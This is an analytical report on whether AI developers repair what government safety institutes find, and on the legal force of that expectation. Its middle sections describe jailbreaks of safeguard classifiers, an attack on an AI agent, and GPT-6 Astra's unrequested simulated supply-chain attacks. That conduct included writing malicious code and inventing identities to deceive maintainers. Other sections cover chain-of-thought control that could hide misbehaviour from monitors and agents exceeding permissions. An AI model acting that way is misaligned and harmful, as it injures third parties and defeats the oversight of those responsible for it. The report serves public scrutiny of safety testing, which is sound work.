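Suppose 5 of 500 new attempts succeeded. The failure rate would have fallen from 8% to 1%, and a user's chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts would be about 10% instead of 57%. That is a substantial improvement, but none of the four statements sets a failure rate that would be low enough. AISI has promised to discuss mitigations with developers where appropriate, and it could tell this one that 1% was still too high, but the developer would make the final decision.

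Releasing the model to selected users would let the developer fix the risk without rushing. This would make sense if the 50 organisations needed the model urgently, and if the developer had checked who they were and could cut off their access. Postponing the release would be safer if the developer couldn't control access reliably, but legitimate users would have to wait.

The developer would have fewer options if it had planned to publish the model's weights on 20 May. A better filter would offer little protection because users could switch it off. Any of the 50 organisations could also leak a copy, which the developer could never get back. The developer could postpone publication, or keep the weights private and offer the model through its own servers. Removing the dangerous knowledge by filtering the training data would mean training the model again, which would take far longer than ten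 days.

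## Do developers fix what the institutes find before release?

OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed many of the weaknesses that AISI and CAISI found, some of them before release. But the fastest recorded fix came after the product launched. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra knowing that the model had carried out unrequested cyberattacks in AISI's simulations. Outsiders can't work out how often developers fix problems before release, because neither the companies nor the institutes publish a full list of findings.

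How quickly a developer can fix a problem depends partly on the kind of problem. A company that hosts its own product can correct a software bug in it within hours. Strengthening a filter against a family of jailbreaks takes longer, and changing how a model tends to behave may require further training.

### A product flaw fixed within a day

In July 2025, CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online for users. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

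CAISI thought at first that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws it had found useless to an attacker. Its testers then combined these flaws with a weakness specific to AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. They reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The repair was quick, but it came after release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its team understand how the system worked, but the team attacked the version that customers already had. The one business day is the time between CAISI's report and OpenAI's fix. Customers were exposed from the launch until the fix, and OpenAI didn't say how long that was. It also didn't mention a second test by CAISI to confirm that the fix worked.

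### Repeated rounds of repair

AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse came closer to what the British government says it expects. The work started in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked them again. The two teams met roughly once a week.

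OpenAI gave the testers much more access than customers get, including its internal policies on biological misuse and versions of its models with some protections removed. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations, which helped them find weak points faster.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's configuration or correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by further training its classifiers, the models that flag dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI says it sorted the reports by urgency, but it doesn't claim to have fixed every problem in them.

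OpenAI reported that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before the jailbreak was ready, but it had switched off bans for the testers. These repairs have the best evidence of any published, because AISI tested the strengthened safeguards itself. But AISI could still get past them, and OpenAI didn't specify which repairs it finished before each launch.

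Anthropic described similar work on the same day, 12 September 2025, in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Both institutes had tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, before it deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The company said they had found weaknesses both before and after deployment, and it gave five examples.

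Anthropic's responses ranged from quick patches to a major redesign. It patched the first set of weaknesses. After the second finding, a universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to address the underlying problem, which should also protect against related attacks. It improved detection and filtering in response to two more findings. The last finding was another universal jailbreak, which Anthropic said it was still using to improve its safeguards, so that repair was apparently unfinished.

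Anthropic did not give dates for these repairs or retest results for individual weaknesses, so readers can't tell which of the five problems remained when Claude Opus 4 was released. The institutes probably know which repairs worked, because they continued to test newer versions of the classifiers.

Both governments endorsed the companies' accounts. NIST said the accounts described "concrete security improvements" resulting from CAISI's work, and UK AISI said it was pleased that the companies had shared what they had learned. This makes it unlikely that the companies invented or greatly exaggerated the fixes. But both bodies referred readers to the companies' posts for details, so most of what the public knows about these tests comes from the companies that had to fix the problems.

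### Did the safeguards get stronger?

The trend in AISI's own tests depends less on what companies choose to disclose. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold rise in the time needed to find jailbreaks, but that figure compares only two leading systems, released six months apart, and covers only biological misuse. AISI said that jailbreaks were taking longer to find for "certain models and categories".

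A comparison of two systems can show what a determined developer can achieve in six months, but not what developers typically achieve. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* noted that safeguards varied substantially in strength between developers and between kinds of misuse. A user who switches to another company's model may therefore encounter much weaker safeguards, even if the first company has fixed everything AISI reported to it.

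The trend also doesn't show how much of the improvement AISI caused. OpenAI, for example, said the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, some by outside partners. AISI's reports clearly contributed, but the company would have made some of the same fixes without them.

Later figures from OpenAI point in the same direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports how often its models refused to help when tested with a fixed set of jailbreaks. On jailbreaks concerning severe biological risks, the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 10.3% and Astra refused 98.2%. On those concerning cyberattacks, Sol refused 59% and Astra 91.5%. OpenAI ran the test without its additional filters. It had designed the jailbreaks to defeat its earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly, and the size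 of the improvement is partly due to the test's design.

Expert time may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, a jailbreak that would take an expert ten hours to find by hand may take very little human time.

### GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks

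The 2025 fixes mostly addressed people misusing a model. AISI found a different problem in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack.

A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through something the victim relies on, such as free software built into thousands of other programs. After AI models had attacked real open-source projects this way, AISI built a simulation to see whether Astra would do the same. AISI gave the model hard cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything the model could reach was fake, and other AI models generated the responses to its actions.

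OpenAI summarised the results in the system card. When the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Its actions included writing malicious code for an open-source project and inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. In many cases it asked for permission first, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

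When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number of attacks fell to 2 in 500 exercises. At that rate, 10,000 similar exercises would produce about 40 attacks, although two cases are too few for a precise estimate. Clear instructions prevented most of the attacks, but they are a precaution the customer has to take, and they don't change the model.

In its own report, published on 28 September, AISI said that Astra made these unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2% for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The figure for Astra in the system card was 12%, but AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card. The two Astra figures may come from different sets of runs or count different actions, so the difference doesn't mean that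 Astra got worse.

### What OpenAI knew, and what it changed

OpenAI had AISI's first results by the time it began releasing Astra on 3 September, because it included them in the system card it published that day. AISI's own report appeared 25 days later. OpenAI may not have had the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol at release, because its summary of AISI's test gives no figure for the older model.

The missing comparison matters because OpenAI justified the release partly by saying that Astra respected security restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own tests supported this. In one, it gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting target that was off limits. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models.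 Its monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI's test ranked the two models in the opposite order. Both sets of results could be right, since a model can learn to leave one kind of forbidden target alone and still attack another. OpenAI cautioned that its planted targets provided limited evidence about other tasks. The disagreement is a good argument for government testing, because AISI found a weakness where the developer's tests had been reassuring.

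OpenAI did not report changing Astra in response. Its summary of AISI's results mentions no fix, and the card's change log, which runs to 29 September, lists corrections, clarifications and new appendices but no change to the model's behaviour. OpenAI may have made a change without announcing it, but the published evidence suggests that it released the model with this tendency and relied on other safeguards to contain it.

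Some of those safeguards were new and could help with this problem. OpenAI extended its internal monitoring system to customers who use Astra with tools. The system checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and it can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that preparing the model for release had required stronger protections against unauthorised actions. The company had tightened its controls after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and that attack is at least as good an explanation for the new monitoring as AISI's test.

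The new monitoring system is arguably the "relevant action" that the British government asked for in 2024, even if another incident prompted it. But if the government expects developers to fix the flaw itself, then on the published evidence OpenAI didn't meet that expectation.

### What the result implies for the public version

Customers get Astra with its cyber classifiers on, so the 29.2% doesn't estimate how often the public version would attack someone. The classifiers might block the malicious code before the model finished writing it, and the monitoring system might stop the conversation. AISI's result also came from a simulation, and the institute couldn't tell whether Astra attacked only because it suspected the targets were fake.

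The safeguards have gaps, however. The monitoring runs while the model works, so a harmful action can happen before the system intervenes, as OpenAI acknowledges. For some requests made through OpenAI's programming interface, the system can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted security professionals access to abilities that it withholds from the public. In a test of simulated attacks of the kind that companies commission to check their defences, Astra completed 7.4% of tasks with the standard safeguards and 76.9% with one form of Daybreak access. Daybreak users do the work that most resembles AISI's exercises, so the model's tendency to attack outside targets matters most for them. OpenAI still monitors these users, but it has relaxed some of the restrictions on what they can do with the model.

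AISI also found that Astra's reasoning could be harder to monitor. Developers often watch for misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes before answering. When AISI told Astra to follow a rule about how to write this working, it complied 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control might be able to keep evidence of misbehaviour out of its chain of thought. Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing any working.

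OpenAI tested whether Astra could evade a monitor in practice, which AISI did not do, and found that the model could sometimes avoid detection when told to. But in one test, a monitor that also had access to the model's actions caught every attack on the planted target. Supply-chain attacks involve a series of visible actions, so they should be easier to catch than, for example, a model deliberately doing badly in an evaluation.

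OpenAI published these findings and called the trend serious, but released Astra anyway. It said it would look for ways to reverse the change in future models and would not accept further deterioration beyond an unspecified limit. This is a second finding that OpenAI disclosed before it had a fix. It deserves some credit for that, since a company that reported only its successes would have left both out.

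### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI was more cautious with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. Reuters reported this on 28 September, the day AISI published its report, citing the Wall Street Journal (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

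This shows that a developer will sometimes withhold a model over a safety problem, even at some commercial cost, but not that a government institute persuaded it to. OpenAI reportedly acted on its own testing, and a report published the same day can't have caused a decision the company had already made.

AISI may still have had some influence. The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra resembles the one AISI had found in its predecessor, and OpenAI had known about that finding for at least three weeks. The finding might have led OpenAI to test more carefully whether the new model stayed within limits. But the summer's incidents gave the company the same reason. They included its agents' attack on Hugging Face and an AISI exercise with live internet access in which, OpenAI reported, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions outside the simulated network.

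### The recorded cases

The table leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra because the published reason for shelving it was OpenAI's own tests.

| Model or product | Tester | What the tester found | What the developer did | Retest by the institute | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Two flaws that could let an attacker take over a user's session | Fixed both within one business day of the report | None reported | After release |
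| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | AISI | More than a dozen reports of weak biological safeguards | Changed the product, its enforcement of policies and its classifiers | Yes, in repeated rounds | Before and during the releases, with no date for each repair |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | AISI and CAISI | Several ways past the classifiers | Patched some weaknesses, redesigned its safeguards and continued work on the latest finding | Yes, of newer versions, but with no published result for each weakness | Findings before and after release, with no date for each repair |
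| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Unrequested supply-chain attacks in simulations | Reported no change to the model in response, but released it with new monitoring | Follow-up experiments, but no reported test of a repair | OpenAI knew by the release date |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Greater ability to control or do without written reasoning | Disclosed the problem and continued research | None reported | No repair by the release date |

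The three cases from 2025 all led to repairs, but neither of the Astra findings had led to a reported repair by the release date. The earlier findings concerned software and filters, which a company can change without retraining its main model. The Astra findings concerned the model's behaviour and abilities, and OpenAI was still investigating why Astra had so much control over its reasoning. Because the problems were of different kinds, the comparison does not show that developers have become less willing to fix things.

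### The repairs and failures nobody hears about

The five entries are also too few to calculate a repair rate, and they weren't chosen at random. AISI says its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic alone revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. The companies have described only a handful of those in any detail, and they had good reason to choose ones they had fixed, because reporting a fix makes them look responsible and disclosing an unfixed flaw would embarrass them and could help attackers.

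Suppose an institute reports 40 flaws in a new model. The developer fixes 20 before release and 10 afterwards, and leaves the other 10 unfixed. If the developer then publishes an account of eight successful fixes, readers will see a perfect record, although only half of the flaws were fixed before release.

Published accounts can also undercount fixes. A company may make a routine repair and never mention it, or keep quiet because describing the repair would reveal how the attack worked. Silence about a finding is therefore not evidence that the developer ignored it. The published cases show that developers can repair what the institutes find and sometimes do so quickly, but not how often this happens.

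A company that publishes an unwelcome finding can still choose where to put it. Socket, a security company, pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings that undercut the company's portrayal of Astra as much better behaved. Those findings were in the system card, a very long document that few customers will read.

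The institutes could correct some of this bias, but AISI publishes only selected results, CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and neither can report on models it never received.

### What a fair measure would record

To measure how well developers respond, an institute would need to count every finding it reported to them, including those they disputed or decided not to fix. For each finding, it would record the version it tested, the date it told the developer, the date of any repair and the date of release. It could then tell whether each repair was made before or after release.

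Merely counting flaws would give trivial and dangerous ones equal weight, so the institute would also have to grade severity. OpenAI already assesses jailbreaks by how many forbidden requests they unlock and how much of the model's ability survives, since a jailbreak that badly degrades the model is of little use to an attacker. For a model's own misbehaviour, it uses a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. An institute could adapt both methods, but it should assign the grades itself, because a developer with a launch date has an interest in low grades.

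The median time to repair has to include flaws that the developer hasn't repaired. Suppose a developer fixes six of ten flaws, after 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 8 days, and the other four are still there after 60 days. The median is 2.5 days for the six repaired flaws and 6.5 days for all ten. Even 6.5 days looks good for a developer that has left 40% of the flaws unrepaired for two months, so the institute should also publish the share of flaws still unrepaired at release and at fixed intervals afterwards.

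Each repair would also need a retest, preferably by the institute and with new attacks as well as the original one. The retest could show that the repair worked, partly worked or failed. Later models would need the same checks, because an old weakness may return in a new model. OpenAI reran known jailbreaks on Astra for this reason and found no material decline.

An institute could publish these figures without helping attackers by releasing totals for each developer, such as "12 severe findings, nine repaired before release, eight confirmed by retest", without describing the flaws. It could add details once a repair was in place, as security researchers commonly do with ordinary software. In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre explored how far such practices could work for AI safeguards. The totals would be less informative for a developer with only two or three findings,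 and a company might object that a high number just meant it had given the testers better access. Publishing the amount of testing alongside the totals would partly answer that objection.

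## Does the expectation bind a developer in law when no statute requires it?

When a minister or an institute says it expects a developer to fix a flaw before release, that statement does not create a legal duty. A court can't order the repair or fine the company just because it ignored the request. Legal duties come instead from statutes, regulations, contracts and court-made rules on negligence.

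The expectation can still matter in a lawsuit brought on other grounds. An institute's warning may help an injured person show that the developer knew of a danger and did too little about it. The warning could also be used as evidence against a company that told customers or investors its product was safe. The rules for such claims are well established, but no court in Britain, the United States or the EU appears to have decided one based on a safety institute's finding. Applying the rules to frontier models therefore relies mostly on analogy.

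### What the access agreements require

If a developer had a duty to repair, it would most likely appear in the agreement under which the developer lets an institute test its models. Britain has published one such agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which lasts 36 months and promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. It sets no date by which AISI must receive a model, and it doesn't require Google DeepMind to repair what AISI finds or to wait for the results. Its general terms describe it as "voluntary, not legally binding".

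English courts usually respect wording like this. In *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), the House of Lords refused to enforce a distribution arrangement between paper companies because the companies had written that it was not a "formal or legal agreement". If Google DeepMind withheld a model, DSIT could complain or end the collaboration, but it could not sue for damages under the memorandum. The memorandum allows separate binding agreements, which might cover matters such as confidentiality. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced a further memorandum on joint research and shared data.

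Less is public about the American agreements. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute access to major models before and after release, and the institute planned to offer feedback on "potential safety improvements". TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* described the memoranda as not legally binding.

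The government and the two companies have since renegotiated. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson said the partnerships "reflect updated MOUs". The Romanian newspaper Jurnalul noted in *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* that the authorities did not disclose what had changed. NIST still writes of "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that the new terms do not make repairs compulsory. Microsoft's description of its own agreement, in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, includes helping to "mitigate" national security risks, which is a shared aim rather than a promise to fix a particular flaw by a particular date.

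Outsiders might never learn that a developer had failed to meet the expectation. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Even a binding promise of access would be awkward to enforce, because damages compensate for a loss, and the loss from a test that never took place is hard to value. A contract could avoid this problem by setting in advance the sum a developer would owe for breaking the promise.

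The strongest legal duties in these arrangements may fall on the institutes. In England, anyone who knowingly receives confidential information must generally protect it, even without a contract. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. An evaluator who leaked a developer's secrets could be in much more legal trouble than a developer that ignored the evaluator's advice.

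### Whom a "legitimate expectation" binds

In British public law, the doctrine of legitimate expectation protects people from public bodies that go back on their promises. Despite its name, it does not require developers to do what the government expects of them. In the *Coughlan* case (1999), a health authority had promised a severely disabled woman that she could live in a particular nursing home for as long as she chose, and then decided to close it. The Court of Appeal held the decision unlawful because no overriding public interest justified breaking the promise.

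Ministers cannot use the doctrine of legitimate expectation to enforce what they expect of a private company, because the doctrine binds only public bodies. A developer might be able to use it against them, though. Suppose AISI promised to keep a finding private for 90 days while the developer worked on a repair, then decided to publish after a week. The developer could ask a court to review that decision. It would have to show that the promise was clear and unqualified, and it could still lose if AISI had found that the public was in immediate danger.

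### What a warning adds to a negligence claim

Negligence is the general legal remedy for harm caused by carelessness. The person suing has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused damage of a kind the law compensates.

A duty of care could be the hardest part of a negligence claim to establish. Makers of physical products have long owed a duty to the people who use them, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). But many of the harms that AISI and CAISI test for would involve a criminal who misuses the model and a victim who was never the developer's customer. English courts are reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's crime. They make exceptions, for instance where the defendant created a source of danger that others could foreseeably set off. A claimant would have to persuade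 a judge that releasing a model with a known flaw was comparable. American states vary in how readily they impose such a duty.

An institute's work becomes useful when a court decides whether a developer took reasonable care. Courts often begin with what others in the same business do, but they can require more. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing when a storm struck off the American east coast. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but the tugs had no working radio sets, and few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, writing that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

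A developer therefore could not defend itself simply by showing that its competitors also launch without waiting for a retest. Custom can also work against a developer, because if most others repair serious flaws before release, the one that doesn't will look careless. The law firm Ropes & Gray predicts something similar for Executive Order 14409, warning that widely adopted voluntary frameworks tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". In a 2024 RAND study of American tort law (the law of civil wrongs), Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey thought developers that neglected the industry's leading safety practices could face substantially greater liability.

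Official guidance has a similar effect. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a majority of the UK Supreme Court held that ordinary employers were entitled to follow a government code on workplace noise, even though some workers lost hearing at levels the code permitted. A developer that followed published guidance could make the same argument. A claimant could point to guidance the developer ignored, such as the ten practices for AI agents that NIST and two security agencies published in October 2026. The White House's unpublished testing framework would help either side less, because a court can hardly infer what a reasonable company does from a document most companies have never seen.

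A private warning from an institute goes further than general guidance because it proves that the developer knew about the specific risk. A principle from the English case *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), which concerned cancer caused by machine oil, fits well here. The judge said that an employer who knew more than average about a risk might have to take more than average precautions. In a harsher American example, *Grimshaw v Ford* (1981), a California court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. It did so partly because Ford's crash tests had revealed a dangerous fuel tank before the company sold the car.

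The warning would show only that the developer knew of the risks it described, so a report that a model can help with a pathogen wouldn't show that the developer foresaw a bank robbery. The rule also gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to dislike testing, because a developer that never lets an institute test its models will have no such report in its files. The law partly corrects for this, because what a developer ought to have known also counts, but that is much harder to prove than what it did know.

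The developer could also dispute causation. The claimant normally has to show that the harm would probably not have happened if the developer had taken proper care. A hacker might have carried out the same attack with a rival's equally capable model, in which case the developer's carelessness made no difference.

Courts may soon hear some of these arguments. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* describes seven lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 that bring negligence and product liability claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT's responses to people in mental distress. In a separate case, the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman alleges that the company released a model despite known safety issues. These cases concern conversations with individual users, so a ruling may not settle what a developer owes to the victim of a cyberattack.

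### Would a careful developer have waited two weeks?

Learned Hand returned to the question of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after an unattended barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. He suggested that reasonable care requires a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. If a precaution only reduces the risk, P should be the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm.

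Suppose an institute warns a developer about a flaw just before launch. Repairing it would take a two-week delay and cost $30 million in lost profit and extra work. The repair would lower the chance of a serious attack by one percentage point, from 1.5% to 0.5%, and such an attack would cause $5 billion of damage. The expected saving is 0.01 × $5 billion, or $50 million, which is more than the $30 million burden, so waiting is justified under the formula.

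The comparison changes if the developer has a cheaper option, such as launching on time with the risky function switched off until the repair is ready. Suppose this would cost only $4 million, but a few attackers would find a way to switch the function back on.

| Precaution | Burden | Fall in the chance of an attack | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch with the function switched off for two weeks | $4 million | 0.8 percentage points | $40 million |
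| Delay the whole launch for two weeks | $30 million | 1 percentage point | $50 million |

Each precaution passes the test on its own, but moving from the first to the second would cost an extra $26 million and avoid only another $10 million of expected loss. On these figures, a developer that did nothing would be negligent, but switching off the function would be enough to avoid negligence.

In a real case, nobody would know the figures this precisely. If the fall in probability could be anything from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, delaying the launch would avoid between $5 million and $150 million of expected loss, and the formula would give no clear answer. An institute's test result doesn't provide the missing number, because P also depends on the attackers and their targets' defences.

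What belongs in B, the burden of precaution, is also open to argument. A delay may hurt customers who would have used the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. English judges can take account of such benefits, and section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006 expressly allows them to consider whether requiring a precaution would discourage a desirable activity. They weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden without doing the multiplication. American judges usually tell juries only to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and a jury may react badly to a company that put a price on other people's safety in its emails.

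The formula also depends on the company being able to pay. A developer worth $50 billion that risks a $500 billion disaster has at most $50 billion to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason for caution. Weil, a law professor, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should therefore award punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct could have led to a catastrophe. This would considerably change existing law.

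### Product liability

A person who sues under product liability law in Europe has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) extends this to software, including AI systems. Member states have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. If a country is late, an injured person can't sue a company on the directive itself, because EU directives bind governments.

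Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including a recall or "any other relevant intervention relating to product safety by a competent authority". Does an institute's finding count as such an intervention?

An AISI finding probably does not count as an "intervention" on its own. The word appears next to "recall", which suggests an authority taking action over a product, whereas AISI sends its findings to the developer and has no power to act on them. AISI is also British and isn't responsible for product safety in any EU country. A lawyer for the victim could answer that "any other relevant intervention" is deliberately broad, and that argument would be stronger if a national regulator in the EU took up the finding and warned the public. The list also includes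 interventions by the manufacturer, so a developer that withdrew its model after a warning might supply the evidence itself. An intervention would not create a presumption of a defect, and no court has yet ruled on these questions.

The answer may not matter much, since a court that must consider all the circumstances can look at an institute's report however it classifies it. The report would do more to weaken the developer's defences. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer could hardly argue that if the institute had sent it a description of the defect. It also could not rely on the defect having appeared after launch if the cause was a software update, or the lack of a safety update, within its control.

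British law is less favourable to claimants. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes a similar strict liability, but it defines a product as goods or electricity, and an AI model that people use over the internet is probably neither. In the United States, product liability is a matter of state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, to proceed so far as it concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeal court reviewed the decision.

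### Broken promises to customers and investors

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if customers rely on it. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 1983 policy statement defines a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so an injured customer would have to sue under a different law.

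If a developer advertised an AI agent as "independently tested and secure" after CAISI had reported a serious flaw that nobody had fixed, that would be a fairly conventional deception case. Breaking one of the Seoul commitments would be a harder case, because the companies made those promises to governments and each company assesses for itself whether its model is below its risk threshold. The FTC would probably need evidence that the company's own assessment had put the model above the threshold, and that ordinary customers cared about the promise.

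The White House accord of September 2026 may offer a stronger basis for enforcement. Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the six signatories promised to remediate the issues they identify, although the accord creates no regulatory requirement. Asked whether it was binding, Trump said that it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Its effect may go further than that, because if a company repeats the promise in its marketing, the FTC can compare that statement with the company's conduct. Failing to keep a promise doesn't by itself make the promise deceptive, but the FTC would have a stronger case against a company that never intended to keep it, or that went on advertising it after it had stopped trying.

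Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices, and the FTC can act against these without showing that a company broke a promise. It must show substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the agency use this power against a hotel group that had poor computer security and had been hacked three times. An unrepaired flaw in an AI agent that exposed customers' accounts would be a close parallel.

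The FTC is now using these powers to investigate AI developers. It confirmed an investigation on 30 September 2026, and Axios reported in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The demands cover security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The agency would need the marketing materials to compare the companies' claims with what they knew.

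The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already suggested that developers should be liable when their agents hack someone during a cybersecurity test, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. That is his opinion, not a ruling. At the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

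A company doesn't usually pay civil penalties for a first deceptive claim unless it has also broken an existing rule or order. More often, the case ends in an order governing the company's conduct, and the company pays penalties if it breaks that order. Such an order is perhaps the most plausible way for a voluntary promise to become a binding duty without a new law. For example, an order could require OpenAI to repair serious flaws that outside testers report.

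Several states have gone further than the FTC by suing OpenAI. Eight attorneys general each filed suit in their own state's courts on 14 October 2026, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*. They allege that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people. Most of the allegations concern harm to users, but Iowa and Nebraska also cite the attack on Hugging Face. Arkansas wants the court to stop OpenAI testing advanced models "until adequate safeguards are implemented", according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*.

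Judges may well be reluctant to agree, because they would be using a general consumer law to impose a restriction that neither Congress nor the British Parliament has enacted. The states also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) noted that the states had not yet proved any of their allegations in court.

In the United States, Rule 10b-5 protects investors by prohibiting false statements of important facts in connection with buying or selling shares, including shares in private companies. It also prohibits half-truths, but the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that saying nothing doesn't break this part of the rule. A developer that kept quiet about an institute's warning would probably not be liable under the rule for silence alone. It might be liable if it told investors that outside experts had tested its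 model but left out the failed test.

Unlike the FTC, a shareholder would also have to prove that the company intended to deceive or was at least reckless. An institute's dated report would be good evidence of what the executives knew when they made the statement.

### What the law won't let officials do

The institutes have protected themselves against claims from developers or victims who relied on a test that was wrong. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) told developers in 2024 that its feedback came "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy". In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the House of Lords held that a bank was not liable for a careless credit reference because it had given the reference "without responsibility". A developer that was sued over a model it released after AISI's tests found no problems would have great difficulty recovering the damages from the institute.

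Victims who sued AISI would probably fare no better. The nearest English precedent is *The Nicholas H* (1995). A surveyor for a classification society, a non-profit body that inspects ships, let a cracked vessel sail with temporary repairs, and it sank a week later. The House of Lords held that the society owed no duty to the owners of the lost cargo, partly because it worked for the collective welfare and the shipowner was already responsible. A court could say much the same of AISI, which also works for the collective welfare, and of the developer, which is already responsible for its model.

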